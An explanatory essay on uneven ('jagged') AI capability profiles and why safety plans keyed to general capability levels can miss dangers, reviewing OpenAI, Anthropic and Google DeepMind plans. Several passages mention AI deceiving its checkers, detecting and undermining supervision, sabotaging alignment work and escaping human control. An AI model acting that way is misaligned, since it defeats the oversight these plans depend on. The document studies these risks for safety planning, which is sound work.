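# Uneven AI Capabilities and Safety Plans Based on Capability Levels

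## Capability levels, uneven profiles and how a plan can fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly but unevenly. The same system can outperform experts at one kind of task and fail at another that most adults find easy. Yet many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use a single measure of overall ability to sort systems into levels, such as "human-level", "superhuman" or "superintelligence", and call for stronger precautions at each higher level. Such a plan can fail if dangerous abilities arrive at a lower level than expected.

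A system's *capability profile* is a list of its scores, one for each skill or domain. A profile is *jagged* if its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the usual human pattern. A *capability level* is a single label or number that sums up a whole profile, and a *level-based plan* is a safety plan that specifies the safeguards or research results needed at each level. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, restricting who may use it, monitoring its use, isolating it from other computers, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). A *danger threshold* is a stated degree of a single ability, such as help with biological weapons, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards.

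### Why planners want levels

Planners have practical reasons for tying safeguards to stages of capability. Doing so gives developers warning time. If they must have strong security in place before systems reach a certain stage, they can build it while systems are still a stage below. It also lets companies and governments make commitments before they know which firm will be ahead or how much money a pause would cost.

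*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents advance commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Its worked example concerns expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, and a model that reaches it triggers additional protections. Developers avoid paying for these protections on models that pose no such risk. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) proposes six capabilities that might serve as tripwires. The news outlet Transformer credits the approach to Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, among others.

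Outsiders can also check a plan of this kind, at least in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that all the developers' policies it studied set capability thresholds, commit the developer to testing whether its models are getting close to them, and prescribe security and deployment measures in response. An outsider who can see the test results can compare them with the thresholds and ask whether the measures are in place.

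These examples use thresholds for single abilities, but the same reasons apply to a general level, which is also simpler to use because a forecaster can extend one line on a chart more easily than thirty. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, criticizes a well-known chart of this kind in a 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The chart, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, plots growing computing power against a scale on which OpenAI's GPT-2 is a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and a straight line continues to an automated AI researcher. A high schooler is better than a preschooler at nearly every skill, so the scale can lead readers to expect each new model to improve just as broadly.

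### From a profile to a level

A planner who uses levels computes a level from a system's profile and attaches safeguards to that level. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ be the system's scores, let *f* be the rule that turns them into one level, and let *S* be the level at which a certain safeguard starts. Suppose that ability *i* becomes dangerous at the score *d*ᵢ. The plan protects people from that ability only if every system with *p*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ also has *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≥ *S*. In other words, a system must reach the level at which the safeguard starts by the time the ability becomes dangerous. The definition of a level does not guarantee this, so anyone who relies on a level-based plan also relies on a factual claim about the order in which abilities arrive.

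The hypothetical scores below show how much depends on the rule *f*. They use a scale from 0 to 100, on which equal scores mean equal standing relative to human experts. The plan in this example has its strongest safeguards start at 80.

| Hypothetical system | Cyber | Biology | Long-term planning | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagged | 95 | 60 | 25 | 60 | 25 | 95 |
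| Flat | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the level is the average score, the jagged system is at 60 and the strongest safeguards stay off, even though it scores 95 at attacking computer networks. If the level is the minimum score, the same system is at 25, even further from the trigger. If the level is the maximum score, it is at 95, and all the strongest safeguards come on, including those designed for dangers in biology and long-term planning.

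The three rules agree for the flat system, so a planner who pictures future systems as flat never has to choose between them. This may be why the problem is easy to overlook. The average also puts the two systems on the same level, although one would be far more useful to a criminal hacker.

Averaging also delays safeguards against cyberattacks until unrelated skills improve. Even if the jagged system scored 100 in cyber, its average would reach 80 only once its biology and planning scores added up to 140, and they now add up to 85. A planner could weight cyber more heavily, but if the other two abilities shared the remaining weight equally, cyber would need about 71 percent of the total for the present system to reach 80, which is close to setting a separate threshold for cyber.

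Each score in the profile is itself a kind of average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, starts from a pattern familiar to users: a model answers one prompt correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. The paper argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable. A biology score of 60 might therefore describe a system that is mediocre throughout, or one that is excellent in a few subfields and useless in the rest. The difference matters a great deal if one of those few subfields is growing pathogens.

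### Three errors

A plan based on a poor summary can fail because a dangerous ability comes early. This happens with the jagged system under the averaging rule, which already has the cyber ability while its average score is still 20 points below the level that triggers safeguards. Until the score reaches that level, people are exposed to attacks that the plan was supposed to prevent.

The opposite mistake is to impose safeguards for an ability the system lacks. Under the maximum rule, the cyber score of 95 also triggers the safeguards designed for a system that can carry out long plans of its own, although this system scores 25 at planning. These safeguards burden researchers and customers without protecting them. Karnofsky wanted triggers tied to the risk in question so that developers would not have to take difficult and costly measures for models that do not pose it. Needless safeguards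 may also do indirect harm, since a developer that has had to apply them has a motive to weaken the plan.

Some plans also rely on AI to do part of the work, and these can fail if the helpful abilities arrive late. AI systems might do research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) or help defend against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Toner points out that if progress were even, it might make sense to wait for AI to improve before pushing hard on these uses. If progress is jagged, AI could be slow to improve at them, so she concludes that people should push them forward now. Better danger thresholds would not solve this problem, because a developer could detect every dangerous ability on the day it appeared and still lack the help the plan relied on.

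Looking at overall ability still has some value. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) observe that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning an attack with a biological weapon, usually require reasoning, coding and domain knowledge together rather than one narrow skill. They suggest that a very jagged system, which may depend on people to fill its gaps, arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than a system with a smooth profile. On this view, the planning score of 25 limits the danger from the cyber score of 95. This argument is reasonable for a system acting alone, but it is much weaker where a competent criminal does the planning and uses the system for the technical work.

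Replacing an average with a separate threshold for each capability removes one blind spot, but the plan can still miss risks that come from several capabilities together. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing work and found that thresholds for individual capabilities do not usually cover these combined risks, such as when a system has one ability at a moderate level and another at a slightly higher level. It also found no agreement on precise thresholds for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

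### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers noticed the unevenness long before they had this word for it. As Morris and colleagues summarize it, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with low-level perception. Machines can therefore be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that look basic, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox.

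The current term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to do comparable, realistic tasks with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. GPT-4 was the most capable model available in spring 2023.

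About half of the consultants (385) worked on a task that the researchers had chosen to be within GPT-4's abilities. They developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 subtasks, from brainstorming and market analysis to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks on average, worked 25.1 percent faster, and produced results that human graders scored more than 40 percent higher than the control group's. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 43 percent, and those in the upper half by 17 percent.

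The other 373 consultants had to tell the head of a fictitious company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes with details that reversed the conclusion it suggested. Without AI, 84.5 percent of them got the answer right. The figure was 70 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who also had the introduction to prompting, so the training seems to have made matters worse. Graders nonetheless rated the AI groups' written recommendations more highly, even when the recommendation was wrong.

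The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem about equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. The experiment showed that experienced professionals, on work typical of their own jobs, could not reliably tell when to distrust the system. Because the team designed the brand task, over several attempts, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, the result does not show how common such tasks are. The experiment also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone, and the GPT-4 of April 2023 is long out of date. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute.

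### Uneven by comparison with people

"Jagged" is a relative term. Morris and colleagues note that nobody is equally good at everything, and that even the average of a large group of people has peaks and valleys. They therefore call a model smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones, and jagged only to the extent that it departs from them. They also propose expressing that extent as a number. The choice of comparison group matters, since a model may look strong compared with average adults but ordinary compared with specialists.

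Levels seem natural partly because a summary of a person's abilities is informative. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Tests designed for people also rely on unstated assumptions, for instance that the test taker has not memorized large parts of the internet. If an applicant has passed the bar exam, an employer can infer a good deal about what else the applicant can do, but far less can be inferred about a language model that has passed it.

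*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated recent systems' scores on eight dimensions and found language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) among the strongest. Action planning and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The systems differed in overall level, but the ranking of the dimensions was largely the same across them. A stable ranking would help planners guess which abilities will come first, though none of these dimensions is a dangerous ability in itself. The gap between strong and weak abilities is wider in the physical world. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the finding that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, while scores on software benchmarks rise sharply.

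The label "human-level" is especially imprecise for this reason. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They add that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks. If a plan reserves its strictest safeguards for the superhuman stage, some superhuman abilities will appear before those safeguards are in place, and the plan's success will depend on whether any of those abilities is dangerous.

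Jaggedness may not last. Morris and colleagues expect it to endure but concede that it could be limited to one period of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacks. Toner is also willing to suppose that AI will eventually surpass people at most or all things, but her argument concerns the time before that. She asks for more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them. A system like the jagged one in the example could do damage during such a gap, well before its planning score caught up.

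## 2023 to early 2025: safety plans written for successive levels of general ability

Between July 2023 and April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or researchers working there, published five documents that divide the future of AI into levels of ability. Four are safety plans. The other, *Levels of AGI*, is a scale for rating AI systems, which a later plan borrowed. Some of the documents define levels by a job that AI could take over, some by the harm it could do, and some by how it compares with skilled adults. Each definition is a different version of the rule *f* that turns a profile into a level, so each misses different things.

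### Levels defined by a job

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team that would try to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, signed the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

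Developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Sutskever and Leike pointed out that this works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they cannot reliably do for systems much smarter than themselves. Their team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said that OpenAI would then ask this system to work out how to align superintelligence. According to *AISN 14*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, OpenAI intended the automated researcher to align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a more capable one, and so on.

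Before trusting the automated researcher, the team wanted a way to train it on tasks too hard for people to grade, using other AI systems to help grade them. It also wanted automated searches for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. To test the whole process, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

This plan depends on AI becoming good at alignment research before it becomes good at anything that would make relying on it disastrous, such as deceiving the people who check its work. The phrase "roughly human-level" obscures this condition because it combines two requirements. The system must be skilled enough to do the research and weak enough for people to supervise. A system with similar levels of ability across tasks can meet both, but a jagged one might argue more persuasively than any person while designing experiments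 no better than a student, which would make it hard to supervise and of little use as a researcher.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, worked out a similar sequence in more detail. He offered it as his own best guess, not a company commitment, and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. The essay has three chapters, defined by the capabilities of the developer's strongest models. Chapter 1 covers the time before "transformative AI", meaning AI that could replace a person in any job suited to remote work, including AI research. Chapter 2, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when the strongest models start to meet that definition but are not yet dramatically superhuman in most domains. Chapter 3 covers the time when they are broadly superhuman.

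Most of the work falls in Chapter 1. Developers need alignment methods good enough to get a lot of useful research out of early transformative AI. Bowman accepted some remaining risk of misalignment, since developers would probably catch a misaligned system before it caused a global catastrophe. Developers also need monitoring and other external safeguards that would prevent serious harm even from a system trying to cause it. Their security must be strong enough to stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers from stealing the weights. In Chapter 2, human-level automated researchers take over much of the alignment work, and security must improve enough to withstand the most advanced states.

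Bowman's definition of transformative AI is close to the minimum rule, because a system must be able to do every remote job to qualify. A system that was excellent at AI research but could not negotiate a contract would still belong to Chapter 1, although it might already be speeding up the development of its successors. He also expected that AI in Chapter 2 would mostly succeed in human-like ways that people could at least loosely follow, which is reasonable if its strengths resemble human ones but doubtful otherwise.

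### Levels defined by danger

The first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from Anthropic (2023), took effect on September 19, 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous biological materials. An ASL is strictly a set of safeguards, but Anthropic also used the label for models, so an "ASL-3 model" is one whose abilities call for ASL-3 safeguards.

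Anthropic based these levels on the risk of catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model. A system trained only to play chess is at ASL-1, however well it plays. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people can do using search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks.

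One dangerous ability is enough to trigger ASL-3, so the policy resembles the maximum rule applied to a short list of abilities. This protects well against a danger that comes early. Poor planning would not exempt the jagged system with a cyber score of 95. The drawback is that ASL-3's requirements come as a package. Anthropic would have to make it unlikely that any attacker other than a state could steal the weights, monitor use inside and outside the company, and have leading experts try to extract help with catastrophic attacks. A model that reached ASL-3 only because it could operate on its own would still have to pass the expert tests for biological and chemical weapons.

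Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the requirements of the next level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government, called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

A pause helps only if the developer notices in time that it has to pause. Anthropic planned to test models every three months and each time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have required without improvements in method. Anthropic proposed to estimate it from general measures of capability, such as a model's average error in predicting text. It aimed to set the tests to give warning at about *C*/6, where *C* is the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning sign at one test and is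 next tested at four times the effective compute, or about 2*C*/3. Its effective compute could then grow by another half before the model became dangerous, which gives the company time to finish its tests.

This calculation holds only if dangerous abilities grow in step with the general measure. Further training on biology, for instance, could improve a model's skill in biology much more than its average skill at predicting text. Anthropic added the quarterly tests partly to catch gains from such fine-tuning and from new tools.

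The policy also depends on models' abilities rising one level at a time. Anthropic defined the levels only up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to building an airplane while flying it. The approach works if models stay near ASL-3 long enough for Anthropic to write the next set of rules. If a model jumped from ASL-2 to ASL-4 in cyberattack ability alone, the company would have no finished safeguards for it.

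### Levels defined by comparison with people

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rated AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, hoped the scale would provide a common language for comparing models and assessing risks, as the levels of autonomous driving do for cars.

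| Level | Performance compared with people | Examples of narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
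| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go, are thus three levels above ChatGPT in performance, but they are in the narrow column. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Physical tasks are excluded. This rule falls between taking a system's lowest score and taking its highest. The jagged system in the earlier example scores 95, 60 and 25. It reaches 60 on two of its three skills, so the rule puts it at 60, the same as the flat system. Its 95 in cyber does not affect the general label.

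*Levels of AGI* is not a safety plan and requires no safeguards at any level. The order of its levels does not indicate which tasks a system will master first. The paper discusses risk mainly through a separate scale of autonomy, which ranges from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. Import AI (2023), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, points out that the paper places misalignment and concentration of power at the highest autonomy level. Clark hoped that people trying to define AGI in policy could refer to the paper.

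In April 2025, Google DeepMind used the scale in its own safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan is meant to prepare for Level 4 systems, which it renames "Exceptional AGI". The level is illustrative and does not trigger safeguards. To prevent misuse, the developer tests for particular dangerous capabilities and adds security, monitoring and access restrictions if it finds them. The paper defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The first defense against it is to train the model well, with AI systems pointing out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. If this fails, the developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and constant monitoring.

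Shah and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human ability, and concluded that developers could not rely on human overseers alone. They also assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump sharply while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI sped up research. They inferred from continuity that developers can prepare for foreseeable abilities and leave more powerful ones for later.

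General ability can rise smoothly while a single skill jumps. In an equally weighted average of thirty skills, one skill can jump from 20 to 80 while the average rises by only two points. The warning time in Google DeepMind's plan therefore depends less on a smooth overall trend than on the separate tests for dangerous capabilities, and on whether someone has thought to test for the right ones.

### What the plans leave for the highest level

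These plans are most detailed for systems near human level and least detailed for superintelligence, where the possible harm is greatest. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no way to steer a superintelligent system and that finding one would take scientific and technical breakthroughs. It planned for the automated researcher to do much of that work. OpenAI still set a demanding standard for success, requiring the team to produce evidence that would convince machine learning and safety researchers. It also acknowledged that a model might one day learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

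Anthropic described ASL-4 only tentatively. Developers would need to make an "affirmative case" that their models would not strategically undermine safety measures or cause a large catastrophe. The company acknowledged that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally impossible to provide in 2023. It expected sufficient security to require new research and several years of planning. It did not define any levels above ASL-4, but suggested they might include systems that could survive indefinitely against concerted human resistance or fully automate scientific research.

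Bowman set the most explicit condition. By the end of Chapter 2, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" either the core challenges of alignment or a related problem, such as making systems accept correction, whose solution would rule out a catastrophic loss of control. He listed no tasks for Chapter 3 because he hoped none would be left. He wrote that if adequate safeguards existed by then, it would probably be because AI had greatly accelerated safety research in Chapter 2.

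A reader commenting on the essay objected that Bowman had not listed any concrete research projects that might lead to a perfect solution. The reader thought that few plausible ones existed and that all of them would probably fail, and proposed instead stopping for perhaps five years or more at systems about as capable as top human experts. The US government and its allies would prevent anyone from building much smarter systems, and researchers could use the time to develop ones trustworthy enough to take over the hardest questions. Another reader doubted that the US government could enforce such a halt worldwide. Only other readers debated the objection; the person who reposted the essay had warned that Bowman was traveling and might not answer.

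The essay partly answers this objection. Bowman required near-perfection only for systems well beyond human level, and he expected researchers to have better models to study and automated colleagues to help them by then. He also told developers to prepare for a pause of unknown length in case they could not make transformative AI safe. None of these points includes a method for producing a perfect solution, so the objection still applies.

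Shah and colleagues left superintelligence to future work because they expected it to have capabilities nobody had yet considered, which would need new safeguards. They also deferred "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns new concepts while in use, partly because the systems of the time seemed weak at learning new skills on the spot. As evidence, they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), however, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5 percent on the first version of the benchmark. This removes one reason for thinking goal drift is distant, though it doesn't prove that it is near.

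Google DeepMind's plan for the step to superintelligence relies on "bootstrapping", in which aligned AI systems design and align their successors better than people could. Its authors, Shah and colleagues, note that only their first line of defense makes this possible. Monitoring may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it cannot ensure that the model does research as well as it can, and people may be unable to tell if it has sabotaged the work. They therefore present automation as a way to speed up alignment research, whereas OpenAI had made automating that research its central goal. They add that AI will probably speed up capabilities research at a similar rate in the near term, and that the longer-term balance is hard to predict.

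### What the authors conceded and what critics added

Most of these authors knew that AI systems would be uneven. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that an ASL-4 system would surpass the best humans "in some key areas of concern", but not in every area. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues separated narrow from general systems and recognized that a general system could be at different levels on different tasks. They rated the language models of 2023 as "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks, and they asked developers to report these differences. They also warned that the order in which systems acquire skills could affect safety, for example if a system gained strong knowledge of chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning.

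Bowman acknowledged that his chapter structure "bakes in the assumption" that levels of risk and capability follow each other fairly predictably, and that nothing guaranteed this. He took his list of goals more seriously than its division into chapters. Shah and colleagues went further and wrote that nobody could name one capability level at which the risks would emerge, because different harms depend on different capabilities. They also postponed the question of how to use AI for safety research because the answer would depend heavily on future systems' capability profiles.

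OpenAI's announcement has no comparable passage, but it also doesn't claim that ability rises evenly. It lists Leopold Aschenbrenner as a contributor, and Toner later criticized his chart for encouraging people to expect an even rise, but that chart is not part of the Superalignment plan. The plan can fairly be criticized for relying on abilities arriving in a particular order without discussing that order.

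Critics of *Levels of AGI* have concentrated on its two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. According to a survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the earlier scale treats a system as either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a column for broad systems that specialize, such as general models adapted to medicine. Both changes describe breadth more precisely, but a planner still could not tell from the label which fields a system has mastered.

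In the comments on *The Checklist*, the reader who questioned perfect alignment objected more directly to its order. The reader argued that AI that made human AI researchers more than five times as productive would be worth stealing, so a developer would need protection against the best-resourced state attackers as soon as it had such a system. The reader thought this would happen well before AI was broadly superhuman, which is when Bowman called for his highest level of security. Bowman listed that security as a task for Chapter 2, so they disagreed mainly about how early developers would need it. Bowman's definition of transformative AI makes the problem worse, because a system could greatly accelerate AI research and still be too weak at other jobs for Chapter 2 to begin.

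### What became of the plans

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team's four-year deadline would have been mid-2027. *The Checklist* and Google DeepMind's plan later included the same idea of using AI to align its successors.

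Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) again described ASL standards as sets of safety and security measures, now with separate thresholds for help with weapons and for autonomous AI research. Version 3.0 is dated February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had once singled out its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards as the policy's most notable feature. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had given up this pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

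Bowman matched the chapters of *The Checklist* to the ASLs in a policy that Anthropic replaced six weeks after he published the essay. The essay was never official, so Anthropic had nothing to withdraw.

*Levels of AGI* has lasted better. A leading machine-learning conference accepted it in 2024 under the title *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, and Genewein and colleagues still used its "Competent" level to define AGI in 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports, from sources dated 2024 and 2025, that the scale puts leading language models at "Emerging", the same label ChatGPT received in 2023. A label that stays the same through years of rapid progress is a poor signal for when to add safeguards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the scale as a first step and proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities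 that an AGI should match, which is closer to measuring a profile of abilities.

Google DeepMind presented its 2025 approach as a research agenda with many open problems. Genewein and colleagues have since addressed one of the topics it deferred, the transition from AGI to superintelligence. The formal measures of intelligence they discuss include a system's average performance across all computable tasks.

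## 2023 to 2025: arguments against "human level" and the move to separate thresholds

While companies were still publishing plans based on levels of general ability, some writers on AI safety began to argue that "human-level" was the wrong point to prepare for. They wanted planners to ask which abilities a particular harm requires and whether a system has them. Companies were making a similar change in their *frontier safety frameworks*, published policies that link danger thresholds to tests and safeguards. They set a separate threshold for each danger, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

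### Sufficient but not necessary

Few people dispute that a system that matched people at every mental task could write computer viruses and do AI research, since people can do both. Human-level ability is therefore sufficient for many dangers, but it may not be necessary, because each danger requires only some human skills. A system that could not recognize faces or follow a joke would fall short of human level, but it might still be able to write a virus.

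Different combinations of skills may also lead to the same harm. Suppose an intruder can shut down a power company's network in two ways. The patient way requires scores of at least 60 in both cyber and long-term planning. The fast way relies on finding software flaws more quickly than any person could, and requires at least 90 in cyber but only 20 in planning. The flat system in the earlier example, with 60 in everything, could use the patient way. The jagged system, with 95 in cyber and 25 in planning, could use the fast one. Anyone who looked only at the jagged system's poor planning would wrongly conclude that the power company was safe from it.

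More generally, let *p*ᵢ be a system's score in skill *i*, and let *m*ᵣᵢ be the lowest score in that skill that method *r* requires. The system is dangerous if, for at least one method, *p*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵣᵢ in every skill. A low score in one skill is reassuring only if it rules out every method that the system's other skills would allow.

The same test applies to qualities such as understanding and emotion, which, as skeptics often point out, language models lack. Their absence makes a model safer only if the harm depends on them. Some writers therefore prefer the word "capabilities" to "intelligence", which leads people to think of consciousness, or of mathematics rather than manipulation. CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, recommends asking what a system can do, how well, and across how wide a range of tasks.

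Human-level ability may not be enough to create some dangers. A system as good as one human researcher, and no faster or cheaper, would speed up AI research about as much as one new employee. If such systems transform research, it will be because developers can run thousands of copies at once or because the systems know more than any one person. The label "human-level" leaves out both of these superhuman advantages.

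### Chess, Go and missing skills

Games offer a test of the claim that a system can make up for a missing human skill with a superhuman one. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Kasparov very likely still had the better feel for a position. Deep Blue made up for this by examining about 200 million positions a second. Even someone who was right that the program lacked Kasparov's intuition would have been wrong to conclude that it could not beat him.

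Go is a more surprising case. Programs began to beat the world's best players in 2016. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and KataGo did not respond until it was too late. Capturing stones by surrounding them is among the first things a beginner learns, so most people would have assumed that a champion could recognize the threat. KataGo had become stronger than any human player without being able to recognize it reliably.

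The Go result is partly reassuring because a person beat KataGo. But Pelrine won by using a weakness that another computer program had found by playing against KataGo. Defenders can rely on a system's flaws only after finding them, and only as long as the developer does not fix them.

Chess and Go don't show that this kind of substitution works everywhere, because they have fixed rules and a program can easily play millions of practice games. Cyberattacks are similar in that an attacker can often test an attack on a copy of the target's software and see at once whether it works. Growing a pathogen takes laboratory work, and each failed attempt uses up time and materials, so a system that didn't know which attempt was likely to work could not easily make up for this by trying them all. The argument is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. AI research probably falls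 in between. A system with poor judgment about which questions to study might pursue many at once and keep what works, but only if it had enough computing power for the experiments.

### A useful shorthand

Some readers who mostly accept this argument still want to keep the label, because people need a short phrase for discussion and the public and legislators grasp "human-level AI" more easily than a list of thirty abilities. They think more detailed language should follow as researchers learn which abilities matter for which harms.

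Talking only about separate capabilities is also risky. Planning, persuasion and deception probably tend to improve together as models grow, but a list may lead people to think that developers can choose the useful ones and leave out deception. A general term makes it easier to remember that the abilities are connected.

Both points support using the label to describe where the technology is heading, but not to decide when safeguards start. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* separates these two uses. It argues that AGI poses terrifying risks of its own, but predicts that the first large-scale harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

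### Choosing what to measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, compares several thresholds that could replace "human level." A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. A threshold based on risk itself, such as the yearly probability of a certain number of deaths, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have long records of failures, which AI developers lack.

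Capability thresholds are a compromise between thresholds based on computing power and thresholds based on risk. Capabilities indicate danger better than computing power does, and developers can measure them more easily than risk. The brief acknowledges that capability thresholds may not account for how people use a system after its release. In a related method, Meta starts with outcomes it considers intolerable, describes how a model could help cause them, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable them.

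A capability can be easy to test but hard to connect with harm. In the autonomy test in Anthropic's first policy, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique from the policy institute IAPS, objects that this result is difficult to translate into a risk to society. It suggests limits such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe. Such limits would be clearer, but nobody could yet measure whether a model stayed within them.

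### Three thresholds, from definition to safeguard

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the approach of its second policy more flexible and nuanced. The policy's CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

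METR reports that Anthropic tested how close Claude 3.7 Sonnet was to the CBRN-3 threshold by running trials in which novices worked with the model's help, checking whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and giving it a public set of biology questions. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that is far enough from every threshold can keep the ASL-2 safeguards. If a model crosses CBRN-3, Anthropic must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it, and must protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, among others. While it adds these safeguards, Anthropic tests the model again to confirm that it does not need stronger ones. In October 2024, the company had not finished defining the thresholds for those stronger safeguards.

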